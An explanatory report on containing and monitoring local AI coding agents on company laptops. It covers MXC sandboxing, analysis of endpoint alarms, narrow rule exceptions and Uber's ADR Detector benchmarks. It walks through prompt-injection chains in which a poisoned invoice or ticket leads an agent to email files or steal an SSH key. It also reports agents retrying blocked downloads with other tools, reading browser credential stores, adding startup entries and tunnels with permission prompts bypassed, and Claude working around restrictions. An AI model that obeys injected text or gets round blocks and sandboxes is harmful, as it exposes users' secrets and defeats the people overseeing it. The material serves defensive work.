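MXC became generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the agents that supported it at release, and Claude Code among those that would support it later. The lack of Claude Code support at release was a large omission, given the agent's popularity with developers.

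The options were at different stages of release. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) still labels micro-VMs on Windows experimental. It does not apply that label to session isolation, which required a test build of Windows in June. *Microsoft just launched native Linux container support on Windows 11* (Endicott, 2026) reported the release of Linux containers in late September.

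In June, Microsoft warned developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, because some generated policies allowed too much. The company promised to fix these before general release. The release suggests it did, but the warning is a good reason for companies to test their own policies.

Central management came later, when Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that Intune, its device management service, was rolling out file and network policies for agents that support MXC. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) lists Intune's control of local agents as a preview. Until these policies reach a company's laptops, an agent's developer sets most of its limits.

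By December, a company could limit a typical coding agent more easily than it could give the agent its own name in the logs. In late November, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still described a coding agent as running in the user's session. The agent's processes could carry a tag marking them as its own, but the page described help from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, in telling agent from human as still to come.

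### macOS and Linux

macOS and Linux already enforced limits on agents. Holmwood notes that Codex uses Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, and on Linux uses Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict system calls. Anthropic's Cowork runs the whole agent in a Linux virtual machine on the laptop and limits its network access to a list of permitted destinations.

MXC also uses Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux its default is Bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own restricted view of the machine. But the same policy can have quite different effects on the two systems, at least in the June code:

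- **Network on macOS.** Seatbelt can't filter connections by host name, so a list of permitted sites becomes permission to connect anywhere.
- **Files on Linux.** Bubblewrap makes the whole disk readable and then hides the paths that the policy denies. An agent could read the user's SSH keys unless someone had thought to deny them.
- **Network on Linux.** The policy can cut the network off entirely. If it permits some sites, Bubblewrap relies on a proxy, which filters only the programs that use it.

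The Bubblewrap profile that Holmwood reproduces denies writing by default but permits reading, although he describes it simply as denying by default. A company with a mix of laptops should test each policy on every system it uses.

MXC offers session isolation only on Windows. On a Mac or Linux machine, administrators can create a separate account for an agent, as they have long done for servers, but they have to set up the file sharing and cleanup themselves.

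### Why a refused action is a better signal

When the operating system blocks an agent's action, the agent has attempted something outside the job that the policy's author had in mind. A permitted file read is ambiguous, because both normal and redirected agents read files they are allowed to read.

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, and an attacker has redirected one of them. If half of the normal sessions read files in Documents, an alert on those reads would fire in about 5,000 sessions. If the policy allows everything agents normally need, perhaps 20 normal sessions would have a request refused. An alert on refusals would then fire in at most 21 sessions, and an analyst could check them all. These numbers are invented, and a badly written policy would produce far more refusals.

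Containing the agent has two advantages over only writing a detection rule for reading SSH keys. Such a rule covers only the files that someone thought to list, but under a policy that lists what is allowed, anything else the agent tries is a possible signal. The policy also blocks the access, whereas an alert about a successful read can come too late, as it probably would have in the theft that Field Effect investigated.

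A refusal doesn't prove there is an attacker. The website agent in Microsoft's example tries to change the server's configuration only because that looks like the fastest way to finish. An analyst needs the session log to find out why the agent tried.

Someone also has to make sure the refusal is recorded. Windows doesn't log refused file access unless an administrator turns on auditing for the files concerned, and a sensor may not collect the resulting events. MXC has an audit mode that records every access, but it is meant for working out a policy with trusted code, and Spcnet.it warns that it effectively switches the sandbox off.

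The user can also override a refusal. According to Millward, an agent that runs into a limit can explain the problem, look for a safe alternative, or ask a user or administrator to act. If an attacker's text prompted the attempt, asking for help gives the attacker a second chance, so the company should log the approval alongside the refusal.

### What limits cost

Every limit could block something an agent needs. Spcnet.it recommends first running the agent in audit mode on a test system to learn which resources it uses. This works well for an agent that builds the same software every night, but less well for an assistant that summarises invoices one week and reviews contracts the next, because a policy based on the first week would block the second week's work.

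Users who are refused too often will ask for wider permissions. The six folders of the agent workspace were a compromise between limiting access and avoiding refusals. They hold most of what a user might want help with, but also much of what a thief would want.

Some tasks leave little to restrict. An agent that answers a user's mail must be able to read messages, including those from strangers, and send replies.

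### An attack that stays within the limits

A company might reasonably ask why it still needs detection if containment works. The earlier example of the poisoned invoice can test this. Suppose that Maria is the employee who wants the total, and that her agent has its own account and a policy that allows it only to read the invoice folder and connect to the model provider and the mail service.

1. **The agent reads every invoice.** The policy allows this, and Maria asked for it.
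2. **The agent sends the text to the model.** The policy allows this too, since the agent can't work without it.
3. **The agent follows the hidden passage and emails the whole folder to a stranger.** The policy allows a connection to the mail service, whoever the recipient is.

Windows doesn't block anything, and the attack succeeds. A stronger container wouldn't help, because the agent never tries to leave it. A list of permitted network destinations can't separate the stranger from a supplier, because messages to both travel over the same connection to the same service. The mail service could hold messages to new recipients until Maria approves them, which would be a sensible extra control but would delay the first message to every new supplier.

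Containment works better against attacks that require the agent to do something outside its job. In the attack that Forever Security reconstructed, Codex had to change its own settings. If the whole agent had run in a container that made those settings read-only, the change would have failed and could have left a clear signal. The limits wouldn't necessarily have stopped an agent from installing a malicious package. Spcnet.it's sample policy for a build agent, for example, permits connections to npm's registry because builds need packages. But the package's code would have run under the agent's limits, with much less to steal.

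Containing the agent does little against malware already running under the user's account, as in the Nx attack, because the malware can read the user's files itself.

So containment reduces the number of attacks defenders have to detect, but the ones that remain look the most like ordinary work. In Maria's case, an analyst would have to notice that she asked for a total but the agent sent the files.

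## Handling alarms set off by ordinary agent work

An analyst can easily miss an email like the one Maria's agent sent if harmless agents have already filled the queue with alarms. Many endpoint rules fire on actions that used to come almost entirely from intruders, such as decrypting a browser's saved logins, and coding agents now do some of these things in ordinary work. Exempting agents from the rules would stop these alarms, but it would also exempt an agent that an attacker has redirected, so a company has to decide on exemptions rule by rule.

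### A week of alarms on Windows

The security company Sophos examined what its Windows sensor flagged below AI agents in the process tree during seven days in June 2026. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* separates blocking rules, which stop an action, from silent rules, which only record it. It groups most of the hits by the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods:

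| Rules | Largest category | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Credential access, 56.2% | Execution, 28.8% | "Disrupt", 4.1% |
| Silent | Evasion, 38.5% | Command and control, 34.0% | Execution, 11.1% |

Credential access means obtaining stored passwords and logins, and execution means running code. "Command and control" normally refers to malware contacting its operator, but here it mostly reflects agents making network calls that look similar. "Disrupt" is Sophos's own category for cases where an extra layer of protection activated. Every such case Sophos examined involved a program with a low reputation score, and none appeared malicious.

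Sophos calculated these shares by counting machines, so a laptop where a rule fired 200 times counts the same as one where it fired once. The shares therefore don't show how many alarms a typical machine produces. They also don't show what proportion of agents set off any alarm, because Sophos doesn't say how many laptops ran an agent without setting one off.

Sophos doesn't publish the number of machines either, but its percentages fit a very small sample. Counts of 41, 21 and 3 out of 73 round to the published 56.2%, 28.8% and 4.1%. A separate breakdown of the credential rules fits counts of 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, but it would be quite a coincidence for both charts to fit such small totals. If this inference is right, the blocking figures come from at most 73 laptops.

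Sophos calls the data a "first-pass, short signal dump". The individual cases are more useful than the percentages because they show what the agents were doing when the rules fired.

### What the agents were trying to do

#### Decrypting the browser's logins

The rule that raised the most credential alarms detects a process decrypting a browser's stored credentials through the Data Protection API, Windows' built-in service for encrypting a user's data. In Sophos's example, Claude Code used a browsing skill from GStack, a popular collection of skills for coding agents. The skill started its own browser program, which began a chain of processes that ran Node.js and then PowerShell, and PowerShell decrypted the credentials.

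The agent was almost certainly automating a browser. gstack's *Setup Browser Cookies* describes a related skill that copies cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in, from the user's everyday browser into the agent's. The agent can then test pages that require a login. The user picks which sites' cookies to copy.

That choice limits what the agent receives, but the agent may still have to unlock more than it receives. SpecterOps' *Dough No! Revisiting Cookie Theft* (2025) explains that before Google improved Chrome's cookie protection in version 127, Chrome on Windows protected its cookies with a key that any program running as the user could decrypt. A program that needed the cookie for a single test site had to unlock the key to all the cookies, which is also what a password stealer does.

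Even when no attacker is involved, the agent has some of the user's logins while it reads web pages, so Sophos is right that the rule should fire. It is better to test pages that require a login by using a test account in the agent's own browser.

In another case that looked worse, Claude closed the running browser, ran a Python script called `decrypt_wp_pass.py` that read the browser's credential stores, and listed the entries in Windows Credential Manager. Claude Code was running with its permission prompts turned off. The script's name suggests that someone wanted to recover a WordPress password, but Sophos doesn't establish this. Its analysts would have called the customer, which seems right because recovering a forgotten password can look identical to stealing one until somebody asks the user.

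#### Switching tools after a block

To install Python, Codex tried at 06:47:35 to download the installer with certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also fetch files. Sophos's sensor blocked the attempt, and Codex tried again one second later with a different output path. About ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations, then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool that can download files. A second rule blocked the bitsadmin download too.

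The file was the genuine installer from python.org, so the aim was harmless. But attackers often use the same method because both tools come with Windows. Blocking it causes a company little disruption if developers have another way to install Python, so the company should keep the rules and offer the agent an approved installer.

Sophos argues that changing tactics after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour outside endpoint alarms, in cases where Claude worked around restrictions. Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A change of tactics is therefore weaker evidence of an attacker than it was, though a series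 of blocked attempts can still be a good reason to pause the agent.

#### Writing to the startup folder

Cursor used PowerShell to write a script into the Windows startup folder, where it would have run at every login, but Sophos's sensor blocked the action. The script's name included that of an application, EZConvert, so the user may just have wanted the application to start automatically. Sophos never obtained the script's contents and couldn't confirm its purpose.

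A startup entry should set off an alarm even if it is harmless, because it keeps running after the session ends and nobody has to approve it again. A user who wants a startup entry can create it themselves.

Elastic investigated a more elaborate case on a Mac in July 2026. A Claude Code session, running with permission prompts bypassed, opened a tunnel, a connection that makes a program on the laptop reachable from the internet without changing the firewall. The session then logged in through a public tunnel address, with the password visible in the command line, and retrieved application metrics. It also installed background jobs to keep the tunnels running, including a job that checked every 60 seconds that the public link still worked.

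Elastic doesn't determine whether the activity was someone running a private dashboard remotely or something more serious. The distinction hardly matters for the rule, because even in the harmless case an administrative application is exposed to the internet. Elastic concludes that analysts shouldn't automatically close alarms about tunnels, credentials or startup jobs just because Claude or Cursor appears in the process tree.

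#### A rule that needed changing

One of Sophos's rules, more than five years old, detects a text format that attackers used to lightly disguise PowerShell commands. Agents now write commands with similar formatting for benign reasons. In this case the action itself is harmless, and the formatting was only ever an indirect sign of an attack. Sophos has already narrowed the rule.

### How many of the alarms are harmless

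Sophos's data can't show what proportion of alarms are false. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, gives an estimate from about 16.9 million alerts at companies monitored by Intezer, which sells automated alert handling. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, were related to AI, and the monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026, which is nearly eightfold. Intezer sorted them as follows:

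| Category | Intezer's definition | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule written before agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Risk | A real exposure without a compromise, such as an agent running with its safeguards off | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 15 |

The 685% is growth in all AI-related alerts, not just those from agents, although coding agents dominate the data. The alerts also include employees giving ChatGPT access to company accounts, uploads to AI services, and phishing emails that use the names of AI companies. The genuine attack activity was this kind of phishing, and none of the confirmed attacks came through a company's own agent.

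Some of the growth may also come from new customers. Fishbein mentions that Intezer expanded to more customers during the study but doesn't say how many. The post also says that alerts grew "18-fold in six months", without explaining how this relates to the other figure. A rapid increase is very plausible, but neither figure can safely be used to predict one company's workload.

The 94.1% is Intezer's classification of the underlying activity. Intezer's automated system gave a separate verdict when each alert arrived, and rated only 79.8% of the alerts benign. At least 14% of the alerts were therefore noise that the system had rated suspicious or worse. The system closed 81.7% of the alerts without human review, slightly more than it had rated benign, and passed 5.4% to a human analyst.

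The study's main weakness is that it can count only the attacks Intezer recognised. If an attacker redirected an agent and the result looked like a developer's normal work, Intezer would have classed the alert as noise. The figures show that most alarms about agents are false, as one would expect when attacks are rare, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody redirected an agent at these companies.

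It can also be hard to separate noise from risk. In all but one of the noisiest detections, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign. The exception, at 37%, was a rule for ClickFix, an attack that tricks people into running a command themselves. Its benign share was lower because the rule fires on agents started with their permission prompts off, which Intezer treats as a risk in itself, and not because it caught more attackers.

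A single rule can produce a large share of the alarms. One rule at one customer accounted for 55% of all the alerts that Intezer's system judged critical. It fired on Expand.exe, a Windows tool for unpacking files, which a coding agent was using to set up a command-line environment. The genuine installer for Claude Desktop set off an alarm called "Ransomware Operations detected" at several companies. Analysts can remove many false alarms by changing only the few noisiest rules.

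### Keep the rule, narrow it, or change the task

Sophos and Intezer both recommend adjusting some rules and leaving others alone. Their cases suggest a procedure for deciding which:

1. **Find out what the agent was trying to do.** Read the user's request and the tool calls around the alarm in the session log. If they don't explain the action, investigate it as a possible attack and leave the rule as it is.
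2. **Suppose that no attacker is involved.** Ask whether the company would still object, because the action exposes a secret, lets someone connect to the laptop, or leaves something running after the session. If so, keep the rule and find the agent another way to do the task.
3. **Look for a difference.** If the action is harmless, find a recorded detail that separates it from the attack the rule was written to catch. The detail has to be one that a redirected agent couldn't reproduce while carrying out that attack. If there is one, narrow the rule.
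4. **Otherwise, keep the rule.** If the alarms are frequent, change the task so that the agent no longer sets them off.

Applied to the cases above, the procedure gives these results:

| What happened | Safe without an attacker? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A browsing skill decrypted stored logins | No, it unlocked the user's own accounts | Keep the rule; give the agent a test account |
| Claude read the browser's credential stores | No | Keep the rule; have the user retrieve the password |
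| Codex used certutil and bitsadmin to fetch Python | Yes, but the method closely resembles an attack | Keep the rules; offer an approved installer |
| Cursor wrote to the startup folder | Not without the user's knowledge | Keep the rule; let the user create the entry |
| An agent wrote oddly formatted PowerShell | Yes | Narrow the rule |
| The Claude Desktop installer looked like ransomware | Yes | Narrow the rule to recognise the signed installer |

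The rules to keep mostly cover credentials and startup entries. Credential access was the largest group among Sophos's blocking rules, so narrowing the other rules would still leave many alarms. To reduce those, a company has to change what its agents do.

#### Changing how the agent works

Administrators can make some of these changes in the agent's own settings. Anthropic's example of a managed configuration for Claude Code denies reads of two common locations for secrets and disables the mode that skips permission prompts. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announces a similar control for Copilot CLI and VS Code.

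Anthropic advises using that mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent can't cause damage. The Hacker News recommends turning it off if it is causing the alarms. Turning it off may not stop them, because a user who approves every prompt will set off the same rules, but it gives the user a chance to refuse.

Running agents in a container or virtual machine, as Fishbein suggests, prevents more alarms. If the user's browser data isn't available inside it, the agent can't decrypt that data. A developer who needs to test pages behind a login has to set up a test account, but this takes only a few minutes and has to be done only once.

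Sometimes a small change to an agent's setup is enough to prevent an alarm. Intezer found an agent that had copied every secret in a Mac's keychain, the system's password store, to a temporary file because it needed one token. Giving the agent that token directly would have avoided both the alarm and the exposure of the other secrets.

### Why exempting known agents fails

The quickest way to silence these alarms is to have the sensor ignore everything a trusted agent starts. Although well-known companies sign the agents and nearly all of the agents' alarms are false, this exemption is unsafe because it also covers a redirected agent, which has the same signature and the same place in the process tree.

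In the theft that Field Effect investigated, the password stealer arrived through a Cursor session. An exemption for everything run under Cursor would have covered the download, the program and the theft. Malware can also start the agent, as it did in the Nx attack, so a company that exempts Claude Code also exempts whatever Claude Code does for malware.

HawkinsOperations, a personal case study in writing detection rules, rejects a global exclusion for PowerShell processes started by Codex. It recommends a narrower exception tied to the program's full path and to a known, versioned software package. The case study points out that a malicious program elsewhere on the disk wouldn't match. However, the exception would still apply to Codex itself if an attacker redirected it.

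The Hacker News suggests limiting rules by the agent's parent process, its working folder or the reputation of the download source. Each is too broad on its own. A redirected agent still has the right parent, and a planted instruction file may be in the right folder. Reputation is a better test, but the malicious package that Forever Security found was on npm, which JavaScript developers routinely use. An exception should require several such conditions, including at least one about the action itself.

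Elastic (2026) has a rule that escalates alerts from agents rather than exempting them. It collects the alerts that Elastic's sensor has raised on processes descended from an AI tool, and produces a critical alert if the same agent process has set off at least two different detections. The rule runs every five minutes over the previous nine minutes of data. It leaves nine named detections out of the count, but the original alerts remain.

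Requiring two different detections filters out alerts from an agent that keeps repeating one harmless action, but it wouldn't filter out every false alarm. If Elastic's sensor had the same two download rules as Sophos's, Codex would have set off a critical alert while trying to install Python, as soon as it switched from certutil to bitsadmin.

### An example of a narrow exception

One of Intezer's false alarms was titled "PowerShell created possible reverse TCP shell". Codex triggered it while running a developer's program locally. Codex's sandbox program, signed by OpenAI, had started PowerShell, which looked for a free port on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, and then started a Python script from the project folder.

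A reverse shell has to connect to an outsider's machine, and this program communicated only with the laptop it ran on. That is the difference the procedure looks for. Suppose that the company can edit the rule and that the rule checks each connection separately. An exception could require all of the following:

- Codex's sandbox program started PowerShell, and the program has OpenAI's signature and its usual full path
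- the connection that set off the rule goes to 127.0.0.1
- the Python script is in the project folder where the session began

The exception should apply to this rule alone, on developers' laptops, and expire after perhaps three months so that someone has to review it. Before using it, an analyst can work through some variations:

| Event | Does the rule still fire? |
|---|---|
| Codex starts a local test server, as in the original case | No |
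| The same script connects to an outside address | Yes |
| A program named `codex.exe` in Downloads starts PowerShell | Yes |
| Word starts PowerShell, which connects to 127.0.0.1 | Yes |
| A redirected Codex tries to open a reverse shell to the attacker | Yes |
| A redirected Codex runs a local script that reads saved passwords | No |

Exempting everything below Codex would also have silenced the second and fifth events. This rule was never meant to catch the last event, so the credential rules have to stay on. The tunnel rules also have to stay on, because a tunnel can make a local program reachable from outside.

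When a company makes an exception for ordinary agent work, it is safer to suppress the alert and keep recording the event, much as Sophos does with its silent rules, than to exclude the activity from protection. Microsoft lists a type of custom exclusion in Defender for Endpoint whose scope includes antivirus scanning and network protection, so an administrator who only wants to silence one alarm could switch off much more. Microsoft's *Common mistakes to avoid when defining exclusions* warns that excluded items could contain threats. If the events are recorded and the developer's project later turns out to have contained a planted instruction file, an investigator can still see what Codex ran.

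## Detecting an agent that has been redirected

A redirected agent can stay inside its container without triggering any detection rule written for human intruders. A defender can still look for the attacker's text, a suspicious sequence of events, or actions that don't fit what the user asked for. Each method relies on different evidence, so one may catch an attack that another misses.

The example that Li and colleagues give for Uber's system, in which an agent reads the user's keys after a request to summarise a ticket, is a good test of all three. Suppose that Claude Code can reach a company's issue tracker through an MCP server, and that the tracker creates tickets automatically from incoming email:

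1. An attacker sends an email, which becomes a ticket with a hidden passage.
2. An employee asks the agent to summarise the ticket.
3. The agent fetches the ticket and follows the passage.
4. The agent reads the employee's private SSH key, which can log in to the company's servers.
5. The agent sends the key to an outside address, then gives the employee an accurate summary.

### Scanning text for injected instructions

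The earliest chance to catch this attack is when the ticket arrives. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint has a feature called runtime protection, which uses the agent's hooks to scan text for prompt injection. Microsoft describes three inspection points:

| Inspection point | What Defender scans | In the ticket case |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The request that the user submits | A harmless request for a summary |
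| Before a tool call | The action the model has requested | Fetching the ticket, then reading the key and sending it |
| After a tool call | The result the tool returned | The ticket, including the hidden passage |

Microsoft gives a very similar example. A coding agent fetches a project's documentation, and the page contains hidden instructions to read a password file and post its contents to an outside address. Defender detects the injection in the tool's response and blocks the action before any data leaves the laptop. In the ticket case, the scan would ideally stop the agent before it read the key.

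If the scan misses the passage, the checks before the next two tool calls may not help much. A request to read a key file contains a path and perhaps a few other arguments, but none of the attacker's wording. Microsoft says the feature detects dangerous actions as well as injection, but its documentation doesn't list those actions, explain how the scan recognises an injection, or give a detection rate.

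#### Which agents Defender covers

For agents without suitable hooks, Defender can inspect the traffic between the agent and its model. *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a guide for administrators, gives the supported agents as of late November 2026:

| How Defender obtains the text | Supported agents |
|---|---|
| Hooks | Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI, GitHub Copilot App, Claude Desktop in Code mode, and the Copilot and Claude Code extensions for VS Code |
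| Network inspection | OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop, ChatGPT Classic, and ChatGPT Desktop in Chat mode |

Network inspection doesn't work with agents that use HTTP/3 (a newer web protocol) or certificate pinning, which makes a program reject any certificate but the one it expects. It also needs separate setup. The standard Intune profile turns on only hook-based inspection, so a company that deploys only that profile leaves ChatGPT Desktop unprotected.

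In June, Shteinberg wrote that support for OpenClaw and Codex was coming soon. OpenClaw is now on the list, but Codex and Cursor aren't. Those two were the agents in the planted-file attack that Forever Security found and the password theft that Field Effect investigated.

Few companies can rely on the feature yet. *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* (Nair, 2026) reports that it is off by default and that in October it was still a public preview that needed test versions of Defender's software. The administrators' guide still calls it a preview and recommends using it on only a couple of test devices.

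#### What a text scan misses

A scan can miss injected text because it doesn't recognise the wording or because the text never passes an inspection point. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md when it starts, so the file's text is neither typed by the user nor returned by a tool call. Microsoft says its approach catches injection wherever the content came from, but none of its three inspection points obviously covers this route. Defender might have to detect the attack from the tool calls alone.

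A scan also has no hostile instruction to find in text like the llms.txt files that pointed agents to unregistered packages.

False alarms are likely wherever people write about attacks. If a security team pastes a real injection into a ticket as evidence, the scan will correctly recognize the injection but wrongly treat it as a threat. Microsoft recommends reviewing alerts from a small group of devices for one to two weeks before a wider rollout. This review should expose common false alarms, but it is a poor way to find missed attacks, because a small group may not encounter any attacks in two weeks.

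### Rules over sequences

A sequence rule ignores what the ticket says and looks at what the agent does afterwards. Reading a secret can be normal, and so can contacting a new address, but an agent that does one shortly after the other deserves attention. Defender has the ingredients for such a rule, because analysts can search agent records together with process, file, network, identity and cloud records, as Shteinberg describes. A rule for the ticket case could work like this:

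1. Take each process that the inventory identifies as an agent, along with everything below it in the process tree.
2. Note when any of these processes opens a file on a list of secrets, such as SSH keys and cloud credentials.
3. Check the connections from the same tree over the next ten minutes.
4. Raise an alert if one goes to an address that no laptop in the company has contacted in the past 30 days.

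This rule catches the agent in the ticket case no matter how the attacker worded the passage. But step 2 needs a record of the file being read. Unless the agent reads the file with a shell command, that record will often have to come from a hook or the session log, and a log that arrives an hour late delays the alert by an hour.

Even an immediate alert comes after the agent has opened the connection, and a private key fits in a single message, so the key may already have been sent. The alert is mainly useful for identifying which key the company needs to replace.

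A legitimate request can produce the same sequence. If a developer asks an agent to log in to a new server, the SSH program reads the private key and contacts an address the company has never used, which matches the rule. However, SSH uses the key to prove who the user is and doesn't send the key itself. The rule can therefore exclude reads by the genuine SSH program and still fire when the agent opens the key with anything else. With this exception, the rule also misses a redirected agent that uses the key to log in somewhere through SSH.

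The rule also doesn't cover familiar destinations, which is a more serious gap. The poisoned invoice that redirected Maria's agent wouldn't set off the rule, because invoices aren't on the list of secrets and the mail service isn't new. Adding invoices to the list and the mail service to the suspicious destinations would catch the attack, but the rule would then also fire whenever an agent did what Maria had asked.

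### Comparing actions with the request

The remaining option is to check whether the user's task required the action. For example, an agent doesn't need a private key to summarise a ticket, or need to send invoices to an unknown recipient to add them up.

This comparison needs a record of the prompt and a judgement about what it implies. At Uber, the ADR Sensor rebuilds sessions from the agents' logs to provide the record, and the ADR Detector uses language models to make the judgement. Uber's system doesn't cover agents that run in the cloud, but similar records are becoming available there. In November, Microsoft (2026) described a management service that, on some connected platforms, shows what an agent was asked to do, what it did and which tools it called.

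#### A cheap first pass and a slower second one

Uber's agents run more than 10,000 sessions a day, most of them harmless, so the ADR Detector tries to settle the easy ones quickly. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-4o made the first pass, looking for:

- phrases typical of prompt injection
- requests that involve credentials or permissions
- changes of role or privilege
- steps that are harmless alone but risky together

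The first pass is supposed to close only clearly harmless sessions and send anything doubtful to the second pass. The ticket session should go to the second pass because it involves a key.

In the second pass, Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the session. It can look up three kinds of information, and it chooses which ones to use:

| Information | What it can show in the ticket case |
|---|---|
| The source code of the MCP tool | Whether fetching a ticket involves the user's SSH key |
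| Threat intelligence, a collection of known attack methods | That the session resembles an injection through outside content |
| Company policy | Whether agents may read private keys or send them outside |

The source code is especially useful because a tool's name and description can be misleading. Without the code, the detector would have to rely on the name and description even when they come from a malicious server.

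#### Attacks generated in advance

The threat intelligence comes partly from analysts and partly from the ADR Explorer, which creates new attacks before the detector is deployed. One agent changes or combines known attacks. A second runs the new attacks in an isolated environment to test whether they work and whether the detector catches them. For the most valuable discoveries, a third writes detection guidance that the detector's second pass can look up.

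The Explorer ranks each attack by a score:

F = ε × σ × τ^1.2

Here ε is how far the attack gets, σ is how harmless it looks, and τ is how much damage it could do. The exponent gives damage extra weight, so doubling τ multiplies the score by about 2.3, while doubling ε or σ only doubles it. The highest-scoring attacks survive and produce new variants for the next round.

Li and colleagues say the process is certain to converge if ρ × μ is below 1, where ρ is the share of attacks that survive a round and μ is the number of variants each survivor produces. If ρ is 0.2 and μ is 4, for example, each round has 80% as many attacks as the one before. The condition ensures that the search ends, but not that it has found the most dangerous attacks.

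#### The ticket attack in practice

Li and colleagues also ran an attack much like the ticket case, based on one that the security company Zenity had published. An email created a Jira ticket containing hidden instructions. When Cursor retrieved the ticket, its agent read local configuration files and sent credentials to an outside server. The detector flagged the injection, the access to credentials and the outgoing transfer.

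This is good evidence that the method can follow an attack through several stages, but it comes from one controlled test of an attack the defenders already knew about. In daily use, the result would arrive too late to protect the key, because the ADR Sensor collects sessions only once an hour.

### The ticket case with small changes

Changing one detail at a time shows where the methods differ. The table gives the results one would expect from how each works, assuming that the company records file reads and that the sequence rule has the SSH exception:

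| Change | Text scan | Sequence rule | Comparison with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably an alert | Alert | Alert |
| The scan doesn't recognise the passage | No alert | Alert | Alert |
| The agent posts the key as a comment on the ticket | Probably an alert | No alert, as the address is familiar | Alert |
| There is no attack, and the employee asks the agent to log in to a new server | No alert | No alert | No alert |
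| An attacker tricks the employee into asking for the key to be sent | Perhaps an alert | Alert | No alert, as the action fits the request |
| The passage only makes the agent write a false summary | Probably an alert | No alert | No alert |

The ADR Detector can do better than the last column in the case of the tricked employee, because its second pass also checks company policy and known attack methods. In an internal exercise of this kind at Uber, participants added their own shell tool to an assistant, then gave it a deceptive prompt that presented downloading and running code as a sandbox test. The detector's alert correctly identified the misuse.

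Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request is most useful when the request is specific. If an employee makes a vague request, such as "get the deployment working", reading a key and contacting a new server might both be reasonable.

### How the ADR Detector performed on benchmarks

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, from Uber's experience, published incidents and earlier benchmarks. It has 302 tasks, 42 malicious and 260 harmless, averaging 28.5 tool calls each. Some of the malicious tasks break company policy without an outside attacker. Li and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, with 38 malicious and 55 harmless tasks.

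For comparison, they ran three other detectors:

- **LlamaFirewall**, from Meta, classifies prompts with a small language model and adds simple rules.
- **GuardAgent** uses GPT-4o to check an agent's behaviour against 47 security policies.
- **ALRPHFS** matches behaviour against 301 stored attack patterns and sends unclear cases to Claude Sonnet 4.

| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks caught (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks caught (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
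|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR Detector | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

The ADR Detector clearly performed best on ADR-Bench, but it had an advantage. The same list of 17 attack techniques organises both the benchmark and the threat intelligence the detector consults. The other detectors were built for different conditions, and Li and colleagues adapted them to this setting.

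AgentDojo is the fairer comparison because outsiders designed it. The ADR Detector still came first, but by a smaller margin. ALRPHFS raised as many false alarms as the ADR Detector and missed six attacks. LlamaFirewall missed only one attack but flagged 21 harmless tasks.

Li and colleagues say the results on the two benchmarks differ because their system prioritises precision on company tasks and recall on injection tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because they used the same prompts for both. A simpler explanation is that AgentDojo contains only attacks hidden in outside content, while ADR-Bench also includes malicious tools, excessive permissions and poisoned data.

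#### Which attacks it missed

| Attacker's aim | An example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in and running something | Instructions hidden in content | 13 of 19 |
| Abusing permissions | Using access that a tool should not have | 1 of 5 |
| Bypassing security controls | A malicious tool that stands in for a genuine one | 5 of 5 |
| Manipulating reasoning or data | Poisoned data that leads to wrong conclusions | 5 of 9 |
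| Disrupting operations | Using up computing resources | 4 of 4 |

These groups are too small to give reliable rates, but the result for permissions is worrying. The central problem with redirected agents is that they misuse access they legitimately have, and the detector caught only one of the five permissions cases, the group most closely related to that problem.

#### What each part contributed

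Li and colleagues then removed one part of the detector at a time and reran ADR-Bench. They report the precision, or share of alerts that were correct, for the first two versions. For the others, precision equals F × R / (2R − F), where R is the detection rate and F is the F1 score.

| Version | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.7% | 100% |
| Without the first pass | 80.5% | 94.3% |
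| Without source code | 57.1% | About 83% |
| Without threat intelligence | 58.5% | About 92% |
| Without company policy | 67.5% | About 100% |

Removing source code did the most harm, increasing both false alarms and missed attacks. Removing policy made no real difference, and the tiny increase without it is probably noise. Li and colleagues suggest that most attacks in the benchmark were obvious enough to detect without a policy check. No test isolated the Explorer's contribution, because removing threat intelligence also removed guidance written by analysts.

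Surprisingly, the detector caught more attacks without its first pass. That pass is supposed to send anything doubtful to the second, but it evidently closed some malicious sessions. Judging by the figures, about 40% of the missed attacks never reached the second pass. Removing the first pass also produced two false alarms, made each task 29% more expensive and increased the average delay by 52%, to 28.1 seconds.

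#### Cost and delay

The complete detector cost 2.4 cents per task and took 18.5 seconds on average. GuardAgent took about half as long and cost half as much. ALRPHFS cost a tenth of a cent, while LlamaFirewall cost 46 cents and took more than 90 seconds.

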